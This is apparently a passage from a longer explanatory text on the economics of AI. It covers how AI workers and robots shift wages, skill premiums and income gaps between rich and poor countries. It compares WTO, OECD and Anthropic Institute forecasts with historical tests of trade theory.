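A hand calculation with the reference economy gives the same result. Suppose the North has 16 skilled and 14 unskilled workers and the South has 34 and 86, so a fifth of the people live in the North. Before AI, the average income is 1.08 baskets in the North and 0.91 in the South. When 50 AI workers arrive, everyone's wage becomes 1.00, which closes the wage gap. AI earns 50 baskets, and 40 of them go to the North's 30 people. This raises the average income to 2.33 in the North, compared with 1.08 in the South.

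The South would have to own 68 percent of the AI to keep its original share of world income. The North started with 23 percent, which would be 46 baskets now that world income is 200. Its wages come to 30 baskets, so it would need another 16 from AI. That would leave the South 34 of the 50 baskets of AI income. The North-South model's own figure is about two-thirds.

In the example, the South must own 68 percent of the AI to keep its share of income because it has 68 percent of the world's skilled workers. AI workers add to the supply of skilled labor, which earns half of all income however much of it there is. A region therefore keeps its share of income if it owns the same share of the AI as it has of the skilled workers. Once there are more than 50 AI workers, graduates start taking unskilled jobs and the required share rises, reaching 74 percent when there are 150.

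The South's actual share of AI capital is a few percent. Hosting somebody else's data center doesn't raise it much, because the owner pays for land and electricity at prices that have little to do with what the AI earns. Owning part of the supply chain or receiving transfers from rich countries would raise it.

In this model, the South's average income would rise in absolute terms, from 0.91 to 1.00, even if it owned no AI. This is because skilled work, which it has little of, gets cheaper.

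The model's builders give several reasons to doubt it. Differences in skill explain only about half of the income gap between countries, so eliminating the skill premium would narrow the gap less than the model implies. The model also leaves out growth, whereas poor countries have historically caught up by moving into more complex industries. And AI may help skilled workers instead of replacing them, in which case wages would diverge too.

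Björkegren (2026), in *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few*, gives a reason to take that last possibility seriously. Fewer than 10 percent of workers in low- and middle-income countries do skilled knowledge work, compared with 41 percent in high-income countries. Today's AI needs a lot of human guidance, so rich countries have far more workers who can use it. Björkegren thinks this advantage might reverse if AI could do whole projects unguided, because a small manufacturer with little schooling could ask it for a marketing plan that would once have needed a team.

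Competition could change this result more than any other caveat. If many companies can supply AI, its price falls to the cost of running it, which may be little more than the cost of electricity, and the gain goes to its users. If each of the 50 AI workers costs 1.00 to supply, the 50 baskets they produce only cover costs, the North collects no rents, and the average income is 1.00 in both regions. The forecast that incomes will diverge therefore assumes that AI suppliers will keep their market power.

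### Robots that replace unskilled workers

Alonso, Berg and colleagues, in the International Monetary Fund paper *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (2020), model AI and robots together as a kind of capital that easily replaces labor. They find three ways in which this capital could leave poor countries further behind.

One is that rich countries use more of it. Firms choose the number of robots per worker by comparing wages with the cost of a robot, so for a rich region A and a poor region D

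$$\frac{Z_A/L_A}{Z_D/L_D} = \left(\frac{w_A}{w_D}\right)^{\sigma}$$

where Z is robots, L is workers and σ is now the elasticity of substitution between them. If wages are ten times as high in the rich region and the elasticity is 3, its firms use 1,000 times as many robots per worker and spend 100 times as much on robots for every dollar of wages. When robots get better, the region that already depends on them gains far more. With an elasticity of 1, both regions gain equally and nothing diverges.

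Alonso and colleagues use a range of 1 to 3 for the elasticity, based partly on a comparison of 43 countries in which robots per worker are about 1.65 percent higher for every 1 percent that wages are higher. They offer this only as a rough guide, since rich countries may have more robots for reasons other than higher wages.

A poor region can also gain through saving. Robots earn high returns in the rich region, so savers in the poor region send their money there, and with an elasticity of 3 the poor region's output falls for a while. In the long run those savers earn interest on the rich region's robots, and the poor region consumes more than it produces. A government that stopped money from leaving would prevent the temporary fall in output but give up almost all of the long-run gain in consumption. So even in this model, a poor region benefits from other countries' machines mainly by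 owning a share of them.

The third way is through the terms of trade, the price of a country's exports relative to its imports. Alonso and colleagues add a second good and a second kind of worker, and let robots replace only the unskilled. Thirty percent of workers are skilled in the rich region and 2 percent in the poor one, and the poor region ends up making only the good that needs more unskilled labor. Robots lower the price of that good. If they replace unskilled workers easily enough, the poor region's output falls permanently.

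In the reference economy, 100 robots that do unskilled work double the supply of unskilled labor, and garments become 29 percent cheaper relative to services. A country that made only garments and used no robots would lose 16 percent of its real income. If 50 AI workers do skilled work instead, services get 29 percent cheaper, and the same country gains 19 percent. Alonso and colleagues say in a footnote that their terms-of-trade effect would reverse if robots replaced skilled workers.

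The North-South example can show how much of the disagreement comes from the kind of labor and how much from ownership:

| | Average income, North | Average income, South | North relative to South |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 1.08 | 0.91 | 1.19 |
| 50 AI workers do skilled work, North owns 80% | 2.33 | 1.08 | 2.15 |
| 50 AI workers do skilled work, South owns 80% | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 100 robots do unskilled work, North owns 80% | 2.63 | 1.01 | 2.61 |
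| 100 robots do unskilled work, South owns 80% | 1.63 | 1.26 | 1.30 |

Changing the kind of labor moves the ratio by 0.3 to 0.5, while changing who owns the machines moves it by more than 1.1. Both the pessimistic model and the seemingly optimistic one therefore predict a wider gap as long as the North owns most of the machines. Their predictions differ on wages and on whether poor countries could become poorer in absolute terms.

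AI is currently ahead of robots, which supports the assumption that machines replace skilled labor. However, "the South" is too broad a category, because cheap skilled work helps a country that sells t-shirts and buys software but hurts one that sells office work. Leigh says cheap machine expertise threatens the service exports of India and the Philippines. In the reference economy, a country that made only services and had no AI of its own would lose 16 percent of its income when the rest of the world got 50 AI workers. An analyst should therefore start from what a country exports rather than its average income, which can be misleading.

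### When a whole country loses

A government can tax AI's winners to compensate its losers, but Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) point out in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* that this doesn't work when the winners live abroad. There is no world government to transfer the money, and national governments care mostly about their own citizens.

In one of Korinek and Stiglitz's models, poor countries export labor-intensive goods, and new technology shifts some of the world's income from labor to capital, which here includes education. Suppose capital earns a third of world income, and the world has twice the capital per worker at which the technology would leave world output unchanged. Each percentage point of income that shifts to capital then raises world output by 0.7 percent and lowers wages by 0.8 percent. Countries with less than 44 percent of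 the world's average capital per worker lose overall, and those with more gain, so a country can lose at one stage of its development and gain later. Korinek and Stiglitz think China may already have passed this threshold.

The same reasoning applies to countries that depend on natural resources, a factor the two-factor models leave out. AI may help factories and power grids use less fuel. If oil earns ten cents of every dollar of world income, and AI shifts one of those cents to engineers while raising world output by 1 percent, oil exporters lose about 9 percent of their revenue. Burning less oil would help the climate but badly hurt countries that rely on oil exports to pay for food.

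Korinek and Stiglitz also expect AI rents to be large. Developing a model is expensive, but running it for one more customer is cheap, so a few companies can serve the whole world. The countries where these companies are based could become what Korinek and Stiglitz call "superstar countries". They argue that poor countries are unlikely to make up for their losses by selling data to the companies, because each additional dataset may add little and better algorithms may need less data.

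Poor countries can no longer count on exporting labor-intensive manufactured goods, the route that made East Asia rich. Korinek and Stiglitz would replace it with several smaller efforts, including AI for farming and services. They also favor spending on schools and infrastructure, which employs many people now and raises productivity later. Internationally, they want rules that let governments tax digital transactions within their borders, a global minimum tax on capital, and competition policy that doesn't depend on the home countries of the largest companies.

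Whether a tax on AI helps a poor country depends on rents, the amount suppliers earn above their costs. In the small open economy described earlier, foreign suppliers sold AI at cost, so skilled workers bore the whole tax. In the example with a monopoly supplier, firms won't pay more than about 0.44 for a unit of AI's work, with or without a tax, so a tax of 0.10 comes out of the supplier's revenue. The government can spend that money on the workers AI displaced. A government therefore needs to know what AI costs to supply before it sets a tax.

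## Putting numbers into the model

The reference economy uses round numbers so that anyone can check the arithmetic. A forecast needs real numbers for what each industry spends on each kind of worker, how many tasks AI can do, how much it saves on those tasks, and how fast firms adopt it. Three teams have recently built such forecasts. Their estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth range from near zero to more than 13 percentage points, mostly because they used different inputs.

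### Where the numbers come from

Most trade models start from an input-output table, which records what every industry buys from every other. The OECD publishes one for 2019 that covers 76 countries and 45 industries. Economists calibrate the model by taking its cost shares, which correspond to the 75 and 25 percent in the reference economy, from such a table, so that before AI arrives the model reproduces the actual economy of that year. Because calibration guarantees this match, the match is not evidence that the model's forecasts are right.

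The next input is exposure, the share of tasks that AI can help with. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the OECD and Harvard's Growth Lab, uses ratings of the tasks in the O*NET database. A task counts as exposed if a language model would let a person do it at least 50 percent faster. By that measure, AI can help with 20 percent of the tasks in India's economy and 40 percent in Luxembourg's, where finance is a much larger industry. If software built on top of language models also counts, the range is from just over 30 to 60 percent.

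Estimates of the saving on each exposed task usually come from experiments. In trials, AI raised performance by 14 percent in customer service and by 56 percent in coding. Filippucci and colleagues use 30 percent, close to Althoff and Reichardt's 27 percent.

New technologies tend to spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. Ten years after becoming easy to use, electricity had reached 23 percent of American firms, computers and the internet had reached 40 percent, and mobile phones had reached 60 percent of people. The OECD paper bases its slow, medium and fast paths for AI adoption on these three figures.

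Multiplying the pieces gives an industry's productivity gain:

$$\text{productivity gain} = \text{gain per task} \times \text{share of tasks exposed} \times \text{rise in adoption}$$

If AI can help with half of a country's tasks, raises productivity on each by 30 percent, and reaches another 40 percent of firms within ten years, the country's productivity rises by 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.40, or 6 percent.

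Elasticities determine who gets that gain. The most important one in a trade model measures how readily buyers switch between the same product from different countries. Economists estimate it from past tariff changes, and it tends to be high for fuel and low for cars. A computer then searches for the wages and prices at which supply equals demand in every market again.

### The WTO: AI as a service that firms buy

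The *World Trade Report 2025* (2025) adds an AI services industry to the World Trade Organization's model of the world economy. This industry uses labor, capital, chips and electricity to build and run AI models, and sells its services to other industries. In the simulation, firms hand over about 3 percent of low-skilled workers' tasks to AI by 2040, and 7 to 9 percent of the tasks of medium- and high-skilled workers. AI also makes trading cheaper, because it can translate, fill in customs forms and plan shipments.

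The four scenarios differ mainly in how far poorer countries catch up. All changes are for 2040, compared with a world without AI.

| Scenario | World GDP | GDP of low-income countries | GDP of high-income countries | World trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No catch-up | +12.0% | +7.6% | +13.7% | +33.7% |
| Poorer countries close half the gap in digital policy and infrastructure | +12.2% | +11.0% | +12.2% | +35.5% |
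| They also catch up partly in using AI | +13.2% | +15.3% | +12.4% | +36.7% |
| They close half the infrastructure gap and catch up in producing AI | +12.2% | +11.0% | +12.2% | +35.6% |

Poor countries gain a lot from using AI well and almost nothing from producing it, as the second and fourth rows show. The WTO's reasons are that countries can import AI and that AI services make up only about 2 percent of world output even in 2040. That small share explains why the result differs from that of the North-South ownership model, where AI earned a quarter of world income, so its ownership mattered a great deal.

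Every kind of worker gains in real terms. The WTO's 2026 slides, *Making trade and AI work together to the benefit of all*, put the gain at 6 to 7 percent for low-skilled workers, about 3 percent for medium- and high-skilled workers, and 17 to 18 percent for owners of capital. The skill premium falls by 3 to 3.7 percent. *Through the looking glass* (Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind the report, finds the same pattern and shows that its size depends on how fast AI grows and how well the factors complement one another.

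The report's headline result, that all workers gain, depends on which forecast of AI's growth it uses. The four scenarios assume that AI services grow by 26 percent a year, which makes the industry about 32 times larger after 15 years. An endnote considers growth of 38 percent a year, a rate the WTO takes from another forecast, which would make the industry about 125 times larger. In that case the real wages and employment of medium- and high-skilled workers fall.

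The trade result also rests partly on weak evidence. About half of the extra trade comes from lower trading costs, and the three largest cuts (30 percent for paperwork, 25.5 percent for translation and 19.5 percent for logistics) come from a survey in which 158 businesses estimated what AI could save them. Only 49 percent used AI at the time. Bacchetta, Bekkers and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing AI for inclusive growth*, call the result the "40 by 40" effect, which rounds it up generously.

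### The OECD and Growth Lab: adoption at home

Filippucci and colleagues estimate how much AI will add to annual growth in income per person in OECD and G20 countries over ten years. In their central scenario, which combines the medium adoption path with the wider count of exposed tasks, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year. The United States, Switzerland and Luxembourg are near the top of that range, and Mexico and Colombia are near the bottom. The range is 0.03 to 0.4 points with slow adoption and 0.2 to 1.2 with fast adoption.

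The hand calculation above gave a 6 percent rise in productivity. Outside the model, the paper multiplies such gains by 1.5 to allow for the machines and buildings that firms add when productivity rises. That makes 9 percent over ten years, or 0.9 percentage points a year, which is close to the top of the central range.

In the trade model, gains also cross borders. When American banks and software firms become more productive, their prices fall and Mexican customers pay less. Gains from abroad make up as much as half of the total in the Latin American and Central and Eastern European members of the OECD. But a country can't rely on them. In one experiment, every country except one adopts AI. The country without AI pays less for its imports, but it also earns less from its exports because rivals undercut it, and its real income may hardly rise. Countries that sell finance or software do worst.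 The effect was stronger in the reference economy, where a country that made only services and had no AI lost 16 percent of its income.

A second experiment lets firms learn about AI from foreign suppliers who already use it. With strong learning, the productivity gains triple in some Latin American countries. However, large effects require learning rates well above those that earlier studies found for other innovations.

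The model can't show who gains within a country. It doesn't distinguish between skilled and unskilled workers, its employment rate is fixed, and it assumes that competition among AI companies passes the gains on to users, so there are no AI rents. *Mind the Gap* (Cerutti and colleagues, 2025), an International Monetary Fund paper, also deals with how AI's effects differ between countries.

### The Anthropic Institute: three futures for the United States

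The largest numbers come from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the Anthropic Institute, which is part of the AI company Anthropic. The paper models scenarios for the American economy up to 2030 without assigning them probabilities. It divides workers into "cognitive" workers (managers, professionals, sales and office staff, 62 percent of the total) and those in other occupations, and assumes that AI affects only cognitive work. In the model, AI automates some of the tasks it affects and makes workers faster at the rest. Displaced workers must search for new jobs, often in unfamiliar occupations.

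The formula for productivity is nearly the same as the OECD's:

$$\Delta\ln \text{TFP} \approx s_L \times m \times d \times a$$

TFP is total factor productivity, m is the share of tasks AI can affect, d is the share of instances of those tasks in which AI is actually used, and a is the gain in each such instance, in logarithms. The formulas differ in whether they include $s_L$, labor's share of income, which is 0.6. Korinek and colleagues include it because AI saves only labor. Filippucci and colleagues leave it out, arguing that workers in the trials also used their computers and offices for less time. With the same inputs, their OECD method gives a gain two-thirds larger.

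| Scenario for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on each | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share automated | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labor's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
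| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The first two inputs are 2.5 and 3 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. The gain on each task, in the logarithms the formula uses, is about 2.7 times as large (0.80 against 0.30). The formula multiplies the three inputs, so AI's direct effect on productivity is 20 times as large in the extreme scenario.

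In the extreme scenario, labor's share of GDP falls from 60 to 45 percent, but GDP is 32 percent larger than it would have been without AI. Workers as a group therefore earn about the same total as they would have otherwise (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60), and the whole increase in GDP goes to the owners of capital. Cognitive workers' total pay is 31 percent lower, while other workers gain nearly as much as cognitive workers lose.

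Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) objects that the model leaves out spending, since people who lose their jobs buy less, which puts other people out of work. Korinek and colleagues concede that their model can't produce this effect. How much it matters would depend on whether capital owners spend or invest their gains as quickly as cognitive workers cut their spending.

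The capital itself is a bigger problem. In the model, a 1 percent rise in what capital earns brings forth 3 percent more of it. Reruns of the extreme scenario with other settings give very different wages:

| Extreme scenario with | GDP | Average wage |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline settings | +32% | +10% |
| Scarcer capital (1 percent more, not 3) | +21% | −9% |
| Unlimited capital at a constant return | +43% | +30% |
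| Cognitive wages that adjust at once | +37% | +2% |
| Cognitive wages that hardly adjust | +29% | +12% |

The last row looks good for workers only because the average leaves out people without jobs, and cognitive unemployment in that row is 24 percent. When wages adjust immediately, cognitive unemployment is under 3 percent, but cognitive pay falls by 42 percent.

Solving the paper's equations without unemployment shows that the average wage falls below its no-AI path if a 1 percent higher return raises the amount of capital by less than about 2.1 percent in the extreme scenario, or about 1.7 percent in the substantial scenario. The paper's baseline is 3 percent, which isn't far above either threshold. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that this is more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would supply, but argue that companies can finance data centers worldwide and build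 them in a year or two.

That defense has to account for a very large increase in capital. Without AI, the model's economy has capital worth about 3.5 years of output. In the extreme scenario it has 56 percent more, so investors would have to supply extra capital worth nearly two years of output between mid-2026 and 2030. The true requirement is probably smaller, because chips become obsolete faster than buildings and a dollar of yearly rent on them corresponds to a smaller stock. Even half that investment would be an extraordinary boom, so the 10 percent rise in the average wage is the least secure number in the scenario.

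Korinek and colleagues also model a case that is worse for workers than the extreme scenario. It combines the substantial scenario's AI with scarce capital and the extreme scenario's disruption (more automation, no new tasks and a harder job search). GDP rises by 7 percent, but labor income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP. Holding cognitive workers' income steady would take 84 percent of the GDP gain.

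### Why the answers differ

| | WTO | Filippucci and colleagues | Korinek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place and period | World, to 2040 | OECD and G20, ten years | United States, to 2030 |
| Share of tasks done with AI | 3% for low-skilled workers, 7–9% for others | About a fifth in a leading country | 4%, 12% or 30% |
| Supply of AI | Grows 26% a year | No limit and no cost | Depends on the supply of capital |
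| Workers | Three skill groups | Change industry freely | Two groups, hard to switch |
| International trade in goods and services | Yes | Yes | No |
| Extra growth per year | About 0.8 points | 0.1 to 0.95 points | 0.4, 3.4 or 13.4 points in the final year |
| Pay of the more exposed workers relative to others | −3 to −4% | Not modelled | −1%, −6% or −34% |

Adoption speed accounts for most of the gap in growth. On the OECD's medium path, AI takes ten years to reach about 40 percent of firms in the leading countries. In the substantial scenario, the share of eligible work done with AI rises from 10 to 40 percent in three and a half years. In the extreme scenario, adoption is even faster and the AI is better.

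Leaving out trade matters less than one might expect. Firms in many countries are getting AI at once, so a model of one large closed economy is a fair approximation of the world. Trade does affect how the gains divide between countries, which a model of the United States can't show.

How easily workers move determines whether a loss appears as lower pay or unemployment. The OECD paper assumes there is no unemployment. In the extreme scenario, a displaced cognitive worker's search outside cognitive work is 4 percent as effective as one within it, compared with 17 percent in normal times.

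When AI takes over more of skilled workers' tasks, their wages fall relative to everyone else's in both models that cover relative pay, as in the reference economy. In both models, exposed workers also lose in absolute terms if AI grows fast enough.

### Telling a finding from an assumption

A reader can often check a forecast by multiplying its inputs. The WTO takes its average productivity gain from the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, whose median estimate is 0.68 percentage points a year. Over 15 years that compounds to 10.7 percent. If the WTO used the median, most of the 12 to 13 percent rise in GDP it forecasts comes directly from that input. Aghion and Bunel's full range, from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, would compound to between 1 and 20 percent.

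The fall in the skill premium is also easy to reproduce. The share of tasks that AI takes over is about 5 percentage points higher for skilled workers than for unskilled workers. In the task formula for several groups of workers, with an elasticity of 1.5 between tasks, that difference lowers the premium by 3.3 percent. This result is only as reliable as the exposure index behind it.

Other results follow from what a model leaves out. Korinek and colleagues assume no rapid progress in robotics, so electricians and cleaners become scarce and their pay rises sharply. They also find that AI adds little to growth through faster research, because research in their model makes workers more productive but never automates another task. They call this effect a likely lower bound. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the web page that goes with the paper, describes the extreme scenario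 as likely driven by AI systems that improve themselves. The paper has no equation for this self-improvement. Korinek and colleagues instead assume a larger productivity gain on each task.

A country's place in the ranking can depend on a single number. The statistical method of Filippucci and colleagues puts intensive use of AI at 0.04 percent of Indian firms, while several business surveys suggest that India is well ahead of the United States, which would put the Indian share at about 9.3 percent. The paper runs both versions and mostly discusses the second, in which India gains as much as 1 point a year, near the top of the G20, mainly because of the higher estimate of AI use.

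The most useful exercises let readers change the inputs. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and how long displaced workers will take to find new jobs, then ran the answers through the model. The median result is close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent higher by 2030. The middle half of the results range from 3 to 19 percent.

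### Inputs that 2026 has overtaken

The exposure ratings are the oldest inputs. Filippucci and colleagues use judgments of what language models and software built on them could do in 2023. The WTO ranks occupations with a 2021 index, which predates ChatGPT. The 2023 ratings measure whether AI would help a person work faster. Yet Korinek and colleagues cite an analysis in which users of Anthropic's model Claude handed over the whole task in about half of chats, and in about three-quarters of the use that went through other companies' software. Up-to-date ratings would raise the share of tasks rated as exposed, most of all in the office work where exposure is already high.

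The gain per task is out of date as well. The OECD's figure of 30 percent comes from trials of early assistants. An estimate from conversations with Claude implies that people finish tasks about five times as fast, though they probably bring it the tasks it does best. Korinek and colleagues start from 35 to 57 percent and say that none of their scenarios can be ruled out. Their modest scenario could still be right about GDP if adoption is slow. But it holds the gain at 35 percent until 2030. Given the price falls described earlier, it is hard to believe that AI will get no better at the tasks it already does.

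AI adoption has also been faster than in the OECD's central path. That path starts in 2024, when an average of 4 percent of firms in OECD countries used AI intensively. In official surveys, the share of businesses using AI rose by about half over the next year in the European Union and the United States. Filippucci and colleagues note that adoption would reach about 60 percent in ten years at this pace, which is their fast scenario. That scenario's range of 0.2 to 1.2 points a year is therefore now a better guide than the central scenario's.

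The trade data are from 2019. By 2025, according to the WTO slides, chips, computers and other goods that AI depends on made up about 17 percent of world trade and 42 percent of its growth.

The most important assumption is that AI services grow 26 percent a year, because the wages of medium- and high-skilled workers depend on it. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on computing has roughly quadrupled every year since 2023. That is only one company, and no industry can keep growing that fast until 2040, so 26 percent could still be the right average. But the 38 percent case, in which those workers lose, now looks at least as plausible as the one in the WTO's headlines.

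## Checking the predictions against evidence

Trade, migration and schooling have given countries large new supplies of land and labor before, and economists have measured what happened to pay. Trade theory has usually predicted the direction of the change correctly when the price of a traded good moved a lot. It has been poor at predicting how much countries trade and how much similar workers earn in different places.

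### American grain and European land

After 1870, railways and steamships made it cheap to send grain from the American prairies to Europe. The land itself could not move, but European farmers now had to compete with the grain grown on it. By Samuelson's reasoning, European landowners should have lost relative to workers, and New World landowners should have gained relative to workers.

Kevin O'Rourke and Jeffrey Williamson, who collected their results in *Globalization and History* (1999), tested this with records of prices, wages and land. Wheat cost 58 percent more in Liverpool than in Chicago in 1870, but only 16 percent more by 1913. With Alan Taylor, they also worked out how wages changed relative to the cost of land:

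| Country | Wages relative to land costs around 1910 (1870 = 1) |
|---|---|
| Ireland | 5.5 |
| Britain | 2.7 |
| Denmark and Sweden | 2.3 |
| France | 2.0 |
| Germany | 1.4 |
| Spain | About 1 |
| United States | Less than 0.5 |
| Australia | 0.25 |
| Argentina (since the mid-1880s) | 0.2 |

The best evidence comes from differences within Europe. Britain, Ireland and Denmark let cheap grain in, while France, Germany and Spain taxed it, and wages rose least relative to land costs in the countries that taxed it. Germany was industrializing fast, which should have raised wages relative to land costs, yet its ratio of wages to land costs rose by only 40 percent, compared with 170 percent in Britain.

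Trade wasn't the only cause, though. Ireland's population fell by about a fifth between 1871 and 1911, mostly through emigration, and that alone would have made workers scarcer relative to land. We therefore can't use Irish wages to work out how much grain imports mattered.

Trade theory is unusually easy to test on grain because wheat is nearly the same everywhere and newspapers printed its price daily. A similar test for AI would need yearly prices for things like a drafted contract or an hour of bookkeeping, and few people collect them.

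### China, India and the former Soviet bloc

The economist Richard Freeman coined the phrase "the great doubling" for the entry of China, India and the former Soviet bloc into the world economy. He estimated that by 2000 it had raised the number of workers in that economy from 1.46 billion to 2.93 billion. Since these countries brought little capital, world capital per worker fell to about 60 percent of what it would have been. Freeman thought it would take about 30 years of saving to make up the difference.

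If capital earns a third of income and the elasticity of substitution is 1, a 40 percent fall in capital per worker lowers wages by 16 percent. This calculation does not test the prediction. Average real pay in most rich countries kept rising, but nobody can observe how fast it would have risen if China had stayed closed. Freeman also counted workers without adjusting for their productivity. Many of the new workers were farmers who sold nothing abroad, so his count overstates the shock to world markets.

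In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson divided the United States into 722 commuting zones, areas where people both live and work. They measured each zone's exposure to Chinese competition by its initial mix of industries, because a town that made furniture in 1990 faced far more competition than one that made aircraft. They used China's exports to eight other rich countries to separate growth in Chinese supply from changes in American demand.

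For every extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade, the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs fell by 0.6 percentage points, and average weekly pay fell by about 0.75 percent. Pay fell mainly outside manufacturing, as in the example of the steelworker who becomes a security guard. Average factory pay hardly changed, possibly because the lowest-paid workers lost their jobs first, which would raise the average among those who remained.

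The model with mobile workers predicted none of the geographic pattern of losses. It assumes displaced workers can immediately take jobs elsewhere, but few people moved away from the affected towns. The specific-factors model and Davis's model, in which wages can't fall, both fit better. The study compares places with one another, so it can't show whether American workers as a whole lost.

This design may also work less well for AI. Autor told Gardels that the China shock hit particular communities and removed whole industries at once, whereas AI will affect jobs everywhere. The United States has already lost millions of clerical jobs, but nobody talks about a "clerical shock" because no town depended on them. China also forced American firms to compete with lower prices, while AI lets many firms cut their costs. Rising profits at firms that are cutting jobs would therefore be consistent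 with an AI shock, but would have been surprising among furniture makers competing with China in 2005.

### Immigration and the mix of industries

In trade theory, a small open economy should absorb extra workers by changing what it makes, with no change in wages. Economists can check this directly using immigration, by splitting the change in a country's mix of workers into two parts. One part comes from industries growing or shrinking, and the other from each industry changing its own mix of workers.

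When the reference economy alone gets 50 AI workers, all of the change in the mix of labor comes from industries growing and shrinking. When the whole world gets them, about a quarter does, and the other three-quarters comes from both industries using more skilled labor. Evidence that most of the change happens inside industries therefore counts against the small-country result.

Israel provides a large natural experiment because immigration raised its population by 12 percent between 1990 and 1994, after the Soviet Union let people leave. The newcomers had more schooling than the average Israeli. Neil Gandal, Gordon Hanson and Matthew Slaughter found in *Technology, Trade, and Adjustment to Immigration in Israel* (2004) that changes in the mix of traded goods did little to absorb them. Israeli industries, like industries around the world, were switching to methods that used more skilled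 workers, and this shift was more than enough to employ the newcomers.

The evidence on wages was similar. Rachel Friedberg (2001) found that pay grew more slowly in the Israeli occupations that took in more immigrants, but immigrants may have ended up in occupations that were already doing badly. When she used the jobs they had held in the Soviet Union to predict where they would work, the negative effect disappeared. Israeli wages therefore barely responded to immigration, as the theory predicts, but through a different mechanism.

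American cities also absorbed immigrants mostly within industries. David Card and Ethan Lewis studied the Mexican immigrants of the 1990s and found that changes in industry mix explained only a small part of how cities employed them, because employers in most industries hired more workers with little schooling. Lewis later used government surveys of manufacturing technology from 1988 and 1993 to compare factories. Those in areas that gained more low-skilled immigrants adopted less automation, although they had planned to adopt about as much as factories elsewhere.

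That finding suggests that firms choose their methods partly according to which workers are plentiful. If AI makes skilled work cheap, firms may find new ways to use a lot of it, and skilled pay would fall by less than a model with fixed methods predicts. But the evidence comes from changes much smaller than a doubling.

### The supply of graduates

The longest test is the growth in the number of American graduates. Katz and Murphy (1992) used data from 1963 to 1987 to estimate that a 10 percent rise in the supply of graduates relative to other workers lowers the college premium, the skill premium measured by degrees, by about 7 percent. That corresponds to an elasticity of 1.4. Over the same period, growing demand for graduates would have raised the premium by itself by about 3.3 percent a year. With an elasticity of 1.4 instead of the reference economy's 1, the 50 AI workers would cut the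 premium by 39 percent instead of 50.

Katz (2025), in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, updates this account. Americans born in 1951 had 5.9 more years of schooling than those born in 1876, a gain of nearly 0.8 years per decade. For those born between 1951 and 1993, the gain slowed to 0.27 years per decade. The college wage premium fell a little when large numbers of graduates entered the workforce in the 1970s, then rose from 1980 as the supply of graduates grew more slowly. In his slides, Katz attributes three-quarters of the change after 1980 to slower growth in supply and a quarter to faster growth in demand.

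The model has done worse recently. The premium has been flat since 2015, but the model predicts it should have kept rising, especially after the pandemic. Katz lists remote work, AI, tight labor markets and inflation as possible reasons. AI can't be the whole explanation, because the plateau began seven years before ChatGPT.

Growth in the supply of graduates can't explain why their wage premium stopped rising either. The Minneapolis Fed points out that it pushed the premium down by about as much each year in the 1980s, when the premium was rising, as in the 2010s, when it was flat. It concludes that employers now find it easier to replace graduates with other workers. The Institute for New Economic Thinking (2025) is more critical, arguing that the premium has barely risen since 2000, contrary to the theory's prediction.

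The central prediction, that a larger supply of skilled labor lowers its relative price, has survived. But the critics are right that an explanation which needs a new elasticity every few decades is less impressive than it looked in 1992. A forecast about AI also needs an estimate of how fast demand will grow, which the theory can't provide.

### Where the theory failed

Wassily Leontief (1953) carried out the first famous test, and his result contradicted the theory. The United States had more capital per worker than any other country, so the theory predicted that it would export capital-intensive goods. Using an input-output table for 1947, he calculated that producing American exports took about $14,000 of capital for each year of labor, while producing the goods that competed with imports took about $18,000.

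Leontief suggested that American workers were about three times as productive as foreign ones, so that America was rich in labor when measured in effective units. Edward Leamer later showed that when there are more than two factors and a country has a trade surplus, the right comparison is instead between the capital per worker in what the country produces and in what it consumes. By that measure, the paradox for 1947 disappears.

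In *The Case of the Missing Trade and Other Mysteries* (1995), Daniel Trefler compared the endowments of 33 countries with the labor, land and capital contained in their trade, using nine factors in all. The theory predicted whether a country would export or import a factor about as accurately as a coin toss. The variance of actual trade in factors was also only about 3 percent of the predicted variance. The fit improved considerably when he let technology differ between countries and let people prefer home-made goods. Donald Davis and David Weinstein (2001) got a closer fit for ten rich countries by also allowing for trade costs, non-traded goods and differences in the mix of labor and capital that industries use.

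Missing trade weakens the small-country result in particular. A country that gains 50 AI workers keeps its wages stable only by exporting many more services. If customers abroad prefer accountants from their own country, more of the extra work stays at home and skilled workers' pay falls further.

The prediction of equal pay across countries fails most plainly. *Immigration and Globalization* (Borjas 2015) cites an estimate that a low-skilled worker earns about 4.1 times as much in the United States as a similar worker in a poor country. If the countries had the same technology, trade in goods should have closed that gap. In Borjas's model, workers in rich countries are more productive both because they are scarce and because of their surroundings, including equipment, courts and well-run organizations. With a wage ratio of 4, his equations imply that scarcity accounts for a factor of about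 1.6 and surroundings for about 2.5.

Borjas uses the model to simulate a world without borders. About 2.6 billion workers move to rich countries, wages there fall by 39 percent and capital owners' income rises by 57 percent. He doubts that the predicted gain in world output, about $40 trillion a year, would appear, because the conditions that make workers productive in rich countries might not survive so much migration. AI's productivity also depends on local conditions. If an AI model does a clerk's work in Dhaka, it uses Dhaka's records and power supply, so counting it as one rich-country clerk will overstate the endowment it adds there.

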